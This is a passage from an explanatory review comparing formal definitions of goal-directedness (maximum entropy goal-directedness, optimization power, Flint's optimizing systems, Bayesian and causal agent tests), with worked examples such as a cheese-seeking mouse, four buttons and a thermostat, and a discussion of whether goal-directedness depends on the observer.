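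A goal predicts little until one says how well the system pursues it. A mouse that wants cheese might get it every time, or only slightly more often than it would by luck. MEG therefore considers every level of success. For a known utility function, the calculation has three steps:

1. For each expected utility that some policy could attain, find the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest entropy.
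2. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts the observed behaviour.
3. Subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The first step applies the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957. Under this principle, one chooses the highest-entropy distribution that fits what one knows, because any other distribution adds an assumption. Here the only assumptions are that the system pursues this goal and that it achieves this level of success.

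Let π be the observed policy and M_U the set of policies from the first step for the utility function U. Then

MEG_U(π) = the maximum, over m in M_U, of E_π[ Σ ( log m(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

The sum runs over the system's decisions D, n is the number of options at each decision, and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that occur when the system follows π. The logarithms are natural, so the score is in nats.

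### A mouse that usually gets the cheese

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A mouse sees where the cheese is and runs toward it 80 per cent of the time. The utility function assigns 1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it.

A policy that gets the cheese with probability p has an expected utility of 2p − 1. The most random policy with that expected utility runs toward the cheese with probability p whichever side it is on. The best predictor of this mouse has p = 0.8, and the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actions is

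0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A uniform guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so MEG is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. If the mouse always ran to the cheese, the best prediction would score 0 and MEG would be 0.69. The mouse's 80 per cent success rate is more than halfway from chance to 100 per cent, but its MEG is little more than a quarter of the maximum.

Suppose a second mouse always finds the cheese when it is on the right, but only 60 per cent of the time when it is on the left. Like the first mouse, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time overall and scores 0.19. Someone who had noticed its trouble with the left side could predict its behaviour better, but MEG uses only predictions that follow from the goal and the level of success.

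In a single decision like this one, MEG for a known utility function depends on the policy only through its expected utility. It equals the entropy of random behaviour minus the entropy of the most random policy that does equally well. MEG is therefore closely related to Garrabrant's proposal, which scores an action by the smallest departure from a baseline that would have achieved as good a result. If the baseline is random behaviour and the two distributions in the Kullback–Leibler divergence are swapped, the two measures agree for any policy that does better than chance.

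On a given task, MEG therefore ranks all policies that beat chance by expected utility. It can't distinguish a mouse that is only mildly interested in cheese from one that badly wants it but often misjudges where the cheese is. Bad luck, however, does not lower the score. A mouse that always chooses the right direction but misses the cheese in a quarter of runs because it slips on ice still scores 0.69, since its choices are the best available.

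### Longer tasks

MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm for Markov decision processes. These are tasks in which the system sees the full current state before each action, and the next state depends only on that state and the action. The most random policies then have a simple form:

π_β(a | s) is proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is roughly the expected total utility after taking action a in state s, with an adjustment for the randomness of later actions. The algorithm computes Q backwards from the last step. The number β sets how much more likely the policy is to take better actions. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, as β grows it approaches the best policy, and at negative values worse actions are more likely. The 80 per cent mouse corresponds to β = ln 2.

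The algorithm finds the best-predicting β by comparing the expected utility of the observed policy with that of π_β. It raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers β if it does worse. Predictive accuracy has only one peak as β varies, so the algorithm can't settle on the wrong value. The procedure also implies that, in these longer tasks too, the score depends only on the policy's expected utility.

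Adjusting β solves a problem with Brian Ziebart's older maximum causal entropy framework, which researchers use to infer a system's goal. If one puts a chosen utility function straight into that framework, doubling all the utilities makes its predictions more confident, although the preferences are the same. The prediction score then improves from −0.13 to −0.018 for a mouse that always gets the cheese, but worsens from −0.53 to −0.82 for the 80 per cent mouse. MEG halves β when the utilities double, so the predictions stay the same.

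### What the theorems establish

The first theorem generalises this point. Multiplying the utility function by any nonzero number, or adding any number to it, doesn't change MEG.

The multiplier can be negative, so a policy that minimises a utility function scores as high as one that maximises it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the function that rewards getting it. In a footnote, MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident, and that a mouse that never gets the cheese is as hard to explain by chance as one that always does. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than random. The negative score seems better for judging whether a system pursues a particular goal, since the fleeing mouse clearly has some goal other than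 getting the cheese.

The second theorem shows that MEG is never negative and can't exceed the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each one. A uniformly random policy scores 0, and a policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. With ten decisions between two options, the limit is 6.93 nats, at which predictions based on the goal give the observed actions 1,024 times the probability that a uniform guess does. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they give more opportunities to see evidence of a goal, so 3 nats is a high score for five such decisions but a modest one for fifty.

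According to the third, a system that can't influence a utility function has a MEG of zero for it. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them is the uniform policy. This is also the baseline MEG uses to measure predictive improvement, so there is no improvement to measure.

The last theorem is about means and ends. Suppose some variables S lie between a system's decisions and a target T, so that once we know S, the decisions give no further information about T. Then MEG for S is at least as high as MEG for T. To prove this, take any utility function over T and give each value of S the average utility that follows from it:

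U_S(s) = Σ P(t | s) U_T(t), summed over the values t of T.

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so both lead to the same predictions. The functions over S include all of these and may include some that predict better.

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that finding evidence of a goal doesn't require looking arbitrarily far ahead, since a system directed at next week's outcome must also appear directed at tomorrow's. This requires that all the system's decisions come before tomorrow's outcome, and that "tomorrow" include everything through which they affect next week. But a high score for tomorrow doesn't establish whether the system cares about tomorrow for its own sake, which the third experiment on Kenton and colleagues' mouse was meant to determine. It also doesn't establish that the system has the distant goals that worry alignment researchers.

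### When nobody knows the goal

Often the observer doesn't know which utility function to test. In that case, MEG is the highest score over a class of functions. The class can be every utility function over some chosen target variables. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to consider, which favour cheese, no cheese or neither. In larger problems, the class might be all the functions a certain neural network can represent, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters along with β.

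The trivial-goal problem returns if the targets include the system's own actions. Shah's construction then gives a function that rewards exactly what the system does, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces. They leave actions out of the targets, whereas Orseau and colleagues penalize complicated goals.

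Leaving actions out isn't always enough, because they can sometimes be inferred from their effects. In a maze where each move leads to a different square, every move can be inferred from the route. If the targets are all the squares on the route and any function of the route may serve as a goal, a creature that follows an arbitrary fixed path again gets the maximum score. The experiments below avoid this by allowing a much narrower set of goals, in which each square has its own utility and these are added up along the route.

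### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried the algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the rest of the top row is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than it meant to go. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square.

One experiment widened the goal from one square to four and measured the goal-directedness of the best policy for each version. The known-utility score uses the actual reward. The unknown-utility score, averaged over several runs, is based on a search with a small neural network for the utility function that best predicts the policy.

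| Squares in the goal region | Known utility (nats) | Unknown utility (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

They say the known-utility score falls because more policies do well when the goal is easier to reach, which makes doing well weaker evidence of a goal. They don't discuss the rise from 16.8 to 18.9 at the end, but the definition allows it. For a best policy, each step contributes log(n/b), where n is the number of available actions and b is the number tied for best. The score therefore depends on ties between actions, and an easier goal can break a tie. For example, a mouse halfway between two pieces of cheese can go left or right equally well, so its first step contributes 0. If someone adds a third piece closer by on the right, and sooner is better, going right becomes the only best choice and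 contributes log 2, or about 0.69. It is unclear whether broken ties account for the rise in CliffWorld, because widening the goal also changes which squares the agent visits.

The unknown-utility score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the goal region. A function that rewards only the squares in that part is harder to satisfy than the real reward and predicts the same behaviour better, so the search tends to find a narrower goal than the one the policy was optimal for.

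With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the known-utility score. This should be impossible if the network can represent the real reward, since a maximum over many functions can't be lower than the score of any one of them. But the search can stop at a function that scores higher only than its close neighbours, so its result is a lower bound on the true maximum.

In the other experiment, the agent moved at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action. The known-utility score was only 2.4 at ε = 0.1, and it fell to 0.20 at ε = 0.5 and 0.001 at ε = 0.8. The unknown-utility scores at the same values of ε were 26.1, 2.9 and 0.10.

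The first drop is surprisingly large for an agent that still takes the best action more than nine times in ten, although MacDermott and colleagues call the decline predictable. A known-utility score of 2.4 means that some very random policy would have achieved the same utility. That policy could probably do so by wandering safely, while the clumsy agent walks near the cliff and sometimes steps onto it. The policies π_β rarely make serious mistakes, but the clumsy agent makes serious and harmless ones equally often. Orseau and colleagues assume errors like the clumsy agent's, so their test would rate it much more favourably. The two methods disagree here because they make different assumptions about how agents fail, and neither derives its assumption from the idea of having a goal.

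### The choice of variables

The mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 if the only target is the side it ends up on, because it ends up on each side half the time, as it would at random. If the targets also include the cheese's side, it scores 0.69. Similarly, a robot that follows instructions may seem to have no preference about where it goes unless the targets include the instruction.

The score also depends on how many options we describe the mouse as having. If we describe it as choosing between toward and away, it can score at most ln 2 = 0.69. If we describe it as choosing among eight directions, only one of which leads to the cheese, the same run to the cheese scores ln 8 = 2.08.

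MacDermott and colleagues accept that the score is highly sensitive to these choices. They recommend reading it as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals. A low score may only mean that the set leaves out what the system was pursuing.

### The situations that arise

MEG averages over the situations the observed policy encounters, so a small difference in behaviour can change the score a lot. Suppose two robots have the same program except for their first move. One goes through the left door into a maze, where it must make 20 moves, each the only correct one of four, to reach a charger before time runs out. It succeeds and scores about 28 nats. The other goes through the right door into an empty room, where nothing it does affects whether it reaches the charger. Its score for reaching the charger is close to zero, although it would have solved the maze just as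 well.

Putting the second robot in the maze would reveal this ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. For example, the agent must maximise utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, which is unlikely for agents built from language models.

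### Three attempted counterexamples

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that MEG goes wrong in several cases.

In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples, a mouse wanders through a grid that contains no cheese. They say that because all strategies are equally good at getting cheese there, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it, and any agent counts as goal-directed toward anything it cannot influence. But every such agent scores zero, by the theorem about influence. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score in this case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. This is true, but it is not a problem for the measure, because a score of zero means that none of the behaviours is goal-directed toward the cheese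 at all.

The case does reveal a different weakness, which is that MEG calculates expected utility from the actual probabilities, not from what the mouse believes. A mouse that searches every corner for cheese seems to want some even if there is none, and we would normally explain the search by its mistaken belief. Suppose instead that the mouse always runs to the left corner, which has cheese in one run out of a thousand, while the right corner never has any. Going left is the only optimal policy, so it scores 0.69. If the probability falls to exactly zero, so does the score, though the mouse may behave the same way for the same reasons.

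In another case, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that the theorem may not apply, depending on what it means to affect a utility function. The theorem's wording does leave room for this doubt, because it requires a causal graph with no path from the decision to the utility, and someone could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to its fate even though the fate is always the same. But MEG is zero with or without the arrow, because the proof needs only that every policy has the same expected utility. The score can become positive if the target is something the mouse does control, such as how soon it falls in, so this case also shows that MEG depends on the choice of variables.

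The third case has two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Each mouse can smell the cheese and observe the other's decision, and they move simultaneously. Rajcic and Søgaard draw this as a graph with a loop, which the formalism doesn't allow, and conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to measure. But their description is inconsistent, because neither mouse can base its move on a decision the other is making at the same moment. If each sees only the other's earlier moves, the loop disappears.

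MEG takes the second mouse's policy as given, as part of the first mouse's environment. It therefore doesn't require working out the best strategies for both mice, which can be very hard because each depends on the other. Suppose the second mouse always runs to the cheese, and each mouse has an even chance of getting it when both arrive. The first mouse then gets the cheese half the time if it runs there and never if it runs away. If it always runs there, it scores 0.69, the same as it would alone.

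This calculation ignores the possibility that the second mouse might adopt a different policy if the first did. It finds the most random policy at each level of success by varying the first mouse's policy while holding the second's fixed. That is unrealistic for animals that learn from each other. Representing how one mouse's policy responds to the other's would require something like the mechanism variables that MacDermott and colleagues set out to avoid.

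## The five definitions applied to the same cases

Two of the definitions may give different results for the same mouse just because they use different information about it, so it helps to compare the information each one requires before comparing their results.

### What each definition takes as input

Optimization power requires the least information. It is calculated from one outcome, a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, and does not depend on what produced the outcome. Flint's definition requires knowing where the system goes from every state in the basin, including states that a disturbance puts it in. The Bayesian test requires a record of inputs and outputs, weighted lists of goals and of devices, and a model of the environment. The causal test requires the results of interventions on mechanism variables. MEG requires a policy and the environment in which it acts.

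MacDermott and colleagues note that a set of recorded runs can replace the policy, since the average over the runs approaches the true score as the number of runs grows. But the calculation also depends on how well other policies would have done, so someone has to be able to run those policies in the environment.

The definitions also differ in where the goal comes from. For optimization power, Flint's definition and MEG with a known utility function, the user supplies the goal or target. For the Bayesian test, the user supplies a list of possible goals. The causal test picks out a variable already in the model and labels it a utility. MEG instead adds a utility function to the model, as a guess about the system's state of mind.

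These differences in input show that the definitions are not equivalent. For example, suppose two machines both press the most valuable button on a panel, but one has a stuck arm and the other would press a different button if the values changed. Their outcomes, record and policy are the same, so optimization power, the Bayesian test and MEG give both machines the same result, while the causal test classifies only the second as an agent. No formula could derive that classification from the button presses alone. The causal test can't replace the scores either, because an arm stuck on the best button and an arm stuck on the worst both fail it but have very different optimization power.

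### Four buttons

Suppose a system has four buttons, worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and presses the same one 20 times. The figures below come from applying each published formula to this invented example, not from the original papers.

For optimization power, the baseline is a random press. The share of buttons at least as good as the one pressed is 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 or 4/4, which gives 2, 1, 0.42 or 0 bits per press.

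For MEG, take the points as the known utility function and use base-2 logarithms, so that the scores are also in bits. Only one policy averages 3 points, which is to press the best button every time. It predicts the presses perfectly, where a uniform guess gives them a probability of 1/4, so the score is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The 2-point button is less simple. The most random policy with an average of 2 points presses the four buttons, from best to worst, with probabilities in the proportions r³ : r² : r : 1. An average of 2 requires r³ = r + 2, so r is about 1.52 and the probabilities are 0.42, 0.28, 0.18 and 0.12. The system always presses the second button, so it scores

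log₂(0.277 / 0.25) = 0.15 bits.

By symmetry, the 1-point button also scores 0.15 and the worthless one 2.

For the Bayesian test, use the closed form for agents and the device mixture that Orseau and colleagues used in their gridworld, with a single unchanging context. For 20 identical presses, the device mixture has a likelihood of

3! × 20! / 23! = 1/1,771.

If the only candidate goal is to earn points, the agent's likelihood is 1/21 when the system presses the best button and 1/(21 × 3²⁰) when it presses any other. With four equally weighted goals that each favour a different button, one goal always fits and the likelihood is about 1/84.

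| Button pressed every time | Optimization power (bits per press) | MEG (bits per press) | Probability of an agent, one goal | Probability of an agent, four goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 2 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 2 points | 1 | 0.15 | 2 in 100 million | 0.95 |
| 1 point | 0.42 | 0.15 | 2 in 100 million | 0.95 |
| 0 points | 0 | 2 | 2 in 100 million | 0.95 |

In the second row, the three methods score a good but not optimal choice differently. Optimization power depends only on the choice's rank, and second place out of four earns half the maximum. The Bayesian test depends only on whether the choice is the best one, so second place scores the same as last. MEG depends on expected utility, and its score is low because a fairly random policy would earn as many points on average while pressing the 3-point button more often than the 2-point one.

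Changing the values confirms this. If the second button is worth 2.9 points instead of 2, the buttons' ranking stays the same, so optimization power and the Bayesian test give the same results. But the MEG of a system that always presses the second button rises from 0.15 to 0.84 bits.

The last column is the same in every row because some goal on the list always fits. MEG also gives every row the same score, 2 bits, if the utility function can be any function of the points earned, because each button then has a function that favours it alone.

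The 20 presses are not enough for the other two definitions. To apply the causal test, someone has to move the points to different buttons, let the system adapt, and see whether its choice changes. They also have to check that it stops responding once its choice no longer affects the points. To apply Flint's definition, someone has to push the arm away from its button during the run and see whether it returns. The points don't affect the result of this test, because a system that always returns to the worthless button converges on a small target as well as one that always returns to the best.

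Moving the points and pushing the arm can give opposite results. If a spring pulls the arm back to the 3-point button, the arm returns after a push but doesn't respond to a change in the points. This system satisfies only Flint's definition. Another machine might read the values at the start of each run and lock its arm over the best button. Its choice changes when the points are moved, but if someone forces the arm onto another button, the arm stays there. This machine satisfies only the causal test.

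### How the scores are related

Optimization power and MEG both give 2 bits for the best button. The two measures agree whenever the system chooses optimally, the baseline is a uniform choice, and each option leads to a definite outcome. Suppose there are n options and b of them are tied for best. The share of options at least as good as a best one is b/n, so optimization power is log₂(n/b). The most random optimal policy gives each best option a probability of 1/b, compared with 1/n for a uniform choice, so MEG is also log₂(n/b).

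For a choice that is better than average but not optimal, MEG can't be higher than optimization power. With the 2-point button, for example, keeping only the random presses worth at least 2 points leaves an even split between the top two buttons. This split averages 2.5 points and has a Kullback–Leibler divergence of exactly 1 bit from random pressing. MEG is the smallest divergence from random pressing that averages 2 points. Since 1 bit is enough to average 2.5, MEG is at most 1 bit, which is the button's optimization power.

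The gap closes if the system makes the choice many times and we score the whole run. Twenty presses of the 2-point button earn 40 points, and random pressing earns at least 40 with a probability of about 0.028. The run therefore has an optimization power of about 5.1 bits, or 0.26 per press, compared with 1 bit per press when we score each press separately. With 1,000 presses, the figure is about 0.15 per press. Cramér's theorem, a standard result about the averages of repeated trials, implies that the per-press figure converges on MEG for any choice that is better than average. For the 1-point button, it falls toward zero because random pressing almost always does better.

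MEG is also related to the Bayesian test. MacDermott and colleagues describe their score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. This suggests removing every device from the Bayesian test except one that chooses uniformly at random. After 20 presses of the best button, the odds favour an agent by 4²⁰ to 21, which is 1.78 bits of evidence per press. This rises to 1.99 bits after 1,000 presses and approaches a limit of 2, which equals the MEG score.

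However, the evidence for each of the other three buttons tends to log₂(4/3) = 0.42 bits per press, not to MEG's 0.15 or 2, because Orseau and colleagues' agent makes large and small mistakes equally often, unlike MEG's policies. If we use MEG's policies as the agents in the Bayesian test and give some prior weight to every level of success, the average evidence approaches MEG in all four rows. When there is a single choice between two options, there is only one way to be wrong, so the two models of mistakes are identical. Both methods therefore give 0.19 nats per run in the long term for the mouse that runs to the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

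Wentworth's identity between maximising utility and minimising description length fits the same scheme. It assigns the four buttons probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, which correspond to code lengths of 0.91, 1.91, 2.91 and 3.91 bits. Each extra point of utility shortens the code by one bit.

Wentworth's distribution is the MEG policy with β = ln 2. If we used it for every system, the gain over a uniform guess would be 1.09 bits for the best button and 0.09 for the second. Doubling all the points would change these gains to 1.59 and −0.41, while MEG's values would stay at 2 and 0.15.

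### The thermostat

The thermostat is the usual borderline case. The one in the earlier example is a box that controls a heater for three hours, and only the sequence on-off-on keeps the room comfortable. Its optimization power is 3 bits compared with a box that flips coins. Its MEG is also 3 bits, because it makes three choices between two settings and gets every one right. On a mild day, when the room would have been comfortable half the time without heating, its optimization power would be only 1 bit if the baseline were no heating.

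Under Flint's definition, the whole room, rather than the thermostat alone, is an optimizing system, provided that we measure the target by temperature. The room, which includes the thermostat, heater and power supply, returns to about 20 degrees from a range of starting temperatures, and does so again after someone opens a window.

Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat "on the knife edge" because it can be described about equally simply as a rule that turns on the heating below a set temperature or as a goal of staying near that temperature. Their gridworld formulas don't reproduce this balance. Suppose a thermostat makes 20 correct choices, ten in a cold room and ten in a warm one, and the device mixture learns a separate rule for each condition. The likelihood is 1/121 for devices and 1/21 for an agent with the right goal, so the probability that the thermostat is an agent is 0.85.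 If there are six equally weighted goals and only the right one fits, the probability falls to 0.49, which is nearly even. But after 2,000 correct choices, the odds with six goals are 83 to 1 in favour of an agent, because the device mixture has two probabilities to learn and the agent mixture has only one error rate. The balance lasts only with weights based on description length, since both descriptions then predict every choice and the evidence never favours either.

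Kenton and colleagues do not count the thermostat alone as an agent, because it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold even if someone had altered the heater to cool the room.

The other definitions also give different results for this change. Suppose that in each hour one setting brings the room closer to a comfortable temperature and the other takes it further away. Once the heater cools the room, the thermostat chooses the wrong setting every time. Its optimization power drops to zero because the outcome is the worst available, and the room stops being an optimizing system with a target of 20 degrees. But the thermostat's MEG for comfort is still 3 bits, and its likelihood as an agent in the Bayesian test is also unchanged. With two settings, both methods detect that its behaviour is systematically related to comfort, but they don't distinguish always choosing the wrong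 setting from always choosing the right one.

### Four more cases

In the table below, an asterisk marks a verdict given by the people who proposed the definition. The other verdicts come from applying the definition to the case.

| Case | Optimization power | Flint's definition | Bayesian test | Causal test | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock that blocks a pipe | 10 bits if one pipe in 1,000 gets blocked anyway | No, unless the water would carry it back | Device, if weights depend on description length | Not an agent* | 0 if staying put is its only option |
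| Ball in a valley | 0 to many bits, depending on the baseline | Optimizing system* | Device | Not an agent | High, if directions count as options |
| Frozen game-playing policy | 20 bits for a win if random play wins one game in a million | Optimizing system, against players it usually beats | Agent* | Not an agent, but its training process is* | High for winning, unless winning is easy |
| System that reliably does the worst | 0 | Optimizing system, if it returns to the worst state when disturbed | Agent, if doing the worst is on the list of goals | Agent, if it adapts when a different action becomes the worst | Maximum*, or negative with a sign added |

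The rock's MEG is zero if the rock has only one option. If we describe the rock as choosing among four positions, only one of which blocks the pipe, its MEG is 2 bits. The formula allows either description.

If the baseline is a random position in the valley, a ball that ends up in the lowest hundredth scores 6.6 bits. If the baseline is what an undisturbed ball would do, the ball scores zero. The Bayesian test should give the ball the same verdict as the falling stone, because a short physical law predicts the ball's whole path.

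In the causal test, if the ball's variable is "left or right", reshaping the valley changes which way the ball rolls, so the graph gets an arrow from the terrain to the ball's mechanism. But the ball would still roll downhill if an experimenter arranged for it to end up in the same place either way. The arrow is therefore not terminal, and the ball fails the test for the same reason as the steel toy that follows a magnet.

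The game-playing policy satisfies Flint's definition if we treat the opponent's moves as disturbances. From many positions, the game tends toward a small set of positions where the policy has won, whatever a weaker player does. The policy's basin is also limited, because editing the network's weights could ruin its play.

Most of the verdicts on the last system are conditional because "reliably does the worst" describes its results but not how it gets them. It might be a spiteful player that looks for the worst move, or a machine with its arm stuck on the worthless button. The causal test distinguishes the two. It labels the points as the spiteful player's utility, just as it would for a player that wanted as many points as possible, because it identifies which variable a system cares about, not whether the system wants more or less of it.

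### Which disagreements are contradictions

Two definitions contradict each other only if both apply to a case and give incompatible answers to the same question. Many of the differences above don't meet this condition.

Some disagreements arise because a definition can't be applied to the available evidence. The causal test gives no verdict from 20 button presses without any interventions, and Flint's definition gives none from a single won game. Neither result should be counted as a verdict that the system has no goal. Many of the "if" and "unless" conditions in the table are there for the same reason. For example, Flint's definition gives a definite answer about the rock once someone has pushed it upstream to see if it comes back.

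Other differences are only of degree. The 2-point button scores 1 bit of optimization power and 0.15 bits of MEG. The first figure means that half the buttons are at least as good, and the second means that a slightly biased random policy would earn as much. The two would conflict only if someone applied the same threshold, such as half a bit, to both scales and counted every system above it as goal-directed.

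The definitions also differ in vocabulary. Flint calls the ball part of an optimizing system, and Kenton and colleagues' test implies that the ball isn't an agent, but Flint never claimed that every optimizing system is or contains an agent. Similarly, in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a reader asked whether gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, is an agent under the causal definition, since it responds to what the parameters will bring about. Someone replied that this does follow from the definition but is very different from what people ordinarily mean by an agent.

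Optimization power and MEG conflict on the worst button only because of a sign convention. For the same utility function and the same uniform baseline, that button has the lowest possible optimization power and the highest possible MEG. With MacDermott and colleagues' optional minus sign for policies that do worse than random, the four buttons have MEG scores of 2, 0.15, −0.15 and −2, in the same order as their optimization power.

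Adding the sign doesn't remove every conflict. In the earlier example with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, a system that flips a coin between the 0 and the 4 has more optimization power than one that always gets the 3. Signed MEG is 0.12 for the system that always gets the 3 and −0.03 for the coin-flipper, which does worse on average than a random choice. Both measures apply here and use the same utilities and baseline, but they rank the two systems in opposite orders. This disagreement depends on scoring outcomes one at a time. If both systems repeat their choices a thousand times and we rank whole runs by their total utility, the coin-flipper's optimization power is close to zero and the two measures agree.

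Orseau and colleagues count AlphaGo's frozen policy network as an agent, whereas under Kenton and colleagues' definition a policy that no longer learns is generally not one. Both cite Dennett, and both verdicts concern the network itself. A longer record of the network's behavior wouldn't settle the disagreement, because they could already agree on all the relevant facts, including that the goal of winning is a short description of what the network does and that the network would play the same moves if the rules of scoring changed overnight. They disagree about whether a system has to be able to adapt to count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues can add that the training process is an agent, but this leaves their verdict on the network unchanged.

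## Whether goal-directedness depends on the observer

Two researchers can agree on everything AlphaGo's frozen network does and still disagree about whether it is an agent. One explanation is that the answer depends partly on who is describing the network. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the question observer-relative, because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of description. MacDermott and colleagues also define goal-directedness through prediction.

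Flint's definition in *The ground of optimization* and Francis Heylighen's similar one seem to make goal-directedness a property of a system's dynamics. Flint's definition doesn't mention prediction by an observer, and a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley whether or not anyone is trying to predict it. Heylighen's definition, which *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses, counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction.

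### What a target set depends on

A critic can reply that the dynamical definitions depend on the observer too. To judge whether a system converges on a small target, an observer must choose variables to describe its state, a way to measure size, and a boundary around the system.

Relabelling the states doesn't change whether a system converges. If a room's temperature settles at 20 degrees Celsius, it also settles at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Leaving out variables can make a difference, as with the billiard table, which has a small target if we include the balls' velocities but not if we include only their positions. But once someone has chosen the variables, the physical process determines whether the system converges.

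Choosing a measure of size is a more serious problem. Suppose the concentration of a pollutant in a lake can start anywhere between 0.0001 and 100 milligrams per litre, and always ends up below 1. On an ordinary scale, the target is about 1 per cent of the starting range. On a logarithmic scale, the starting range covers six factors of ten and the target covers four, or two thirds of the range. Neither scale is wrong. The problem disappears if the system converges on a single point, because any measure that spreads size smoothly over the range gives a point a size of zero. The natural measure in physics, the volume of a set of exact states, doesn't help because, by Liouville's theorem, that volume stays the same as an isolated system evolves.

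The need for a boundary is the weakest of the three grounds for calling the definitions relative. The air in a heated room returns to 20 degrees if the system includes the thermostat and heater, while the air alone drifts toward the outdoor temperature. These are two different systems, so their different behavior doesn't show that goal-directedness is relative, just as the different weights of a car and its engine don't show that weight is relative.

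The critic could also ask who chooses the target. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) treats the dynamics of an agent and its environment as physical and, in principle, testable, but it treats the "good set", the states the agent is supposed to stay in, as something the observer imposes. For a robot, this set might come from the designer's specification. For an organism, it might represent a biologist's hypothesis about how the organism evolved. Another observer could attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system.

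Flint's definition leaves less to the observer, because the dynamics determine which sets of states a system converges on. There are always several such sets, since a ball that ends up at the bottom of a valley also ends up in the lowest tenth of it. But there is generally a smallest one, which the observer doesn't have to choose.

*A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency that draws on biology, offers another way to avoid the choice. It defines an organism's goal-directedness as its tendency to maintain, recover or create the conditions it needs to survive. No observer has to supply this target, whereas someone outside a machine usually sets the machine's goal. But the definition excludes the guided missile, and it has difficulty with a honeybee that dies after stinging an intruder. One could answer that the relevant survival is the hive's, but then the result depends on where we draw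 the organism's boundary.

Heylighen also requires a goal-directed system to be far from equilibrium. He does this to exclude a ball in a bowl, because people don't intuitively see its return to the bottom as goal-directedness. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* points out that the requirement also excludes creatures in Lenia, a simulated world similar to the Game of Life but with continuous states. These creatures meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness, but their world has no obvious equivalent of energy. The paper suggests that features of the dynamics, such as the attractor's number of dimensions and the shape of the basin near its edge, might be enough to place the ball, the Lenia creatures and living things on one scale. Someone would still have to decide how much each feature counts.

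### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every attribution of agency is relative. They start from the account by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, and divide it into four properties: an agent is an individual, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. To decide whether a system has these properties, one needs a reference frame, which consists of four commitments:

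1. a boundary between the system and its surroundings
2. a reference object, such as a set of causal variables, for deciding whether the system causes its own actions
3. a principle for deciding whether the system is meaningfully pursuing a goal
4. a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

On individuality, Abel and colleagues argue that most agents have several plausible boundaries. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. Similarly, the boundary of a learning program could enclose its whole neural network or only the last few layers. Moving the boundary can change important quantities, including which policy is best. Abel and colleagues recognise that individuality may seem different from the other properties because it concerns which system we are asking about,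 so they don't rely on it for their case.

They explain what it means to be the source of an action by comparing a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over with a bird that flaps its wings. The energy that topples the wall comes from outside it, while the bird's movement begins inside the bird. For a general test, they use Kenton and colleagues' causal method, whose result depends on which variables the model includes. But the models in the thermometer example didn't contradict each other, because they described different decisions.

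The argument about goals begins with the trivial-goal problem. Abel and colleagues remark that a rock could have the goal of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also mention a reward of zero for everything, which fits any behaviour, like the constant utility functions that are a problem for Jørgensen and colleagues' definition. Some further principle has to exclude such goals, and researchers have used simplicity, maximum entropy and Dennett's criterion of usefulness. These principles aren't necessarily equally good. A constant reward predicts nothing about behaviour, so any principle based on prediction will exclude it.

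Their example for adaptation is a policy that gives a fixed action for each input. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts, since different inputs produce different actions, but not if adaptation means giving a new response to an old input. The policy's behavior is the same in both frames, and only the meaning of "adaptive" differs.

Abel and colleagues describe their case as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of reference frames and a proof of their claim to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest choosing the one that predicts or explains best. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with their description of the choices as arbitrary. Their arguments show that someone has to choose, but a choice made for good reasons isn't arbitrary.

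### Real patterns

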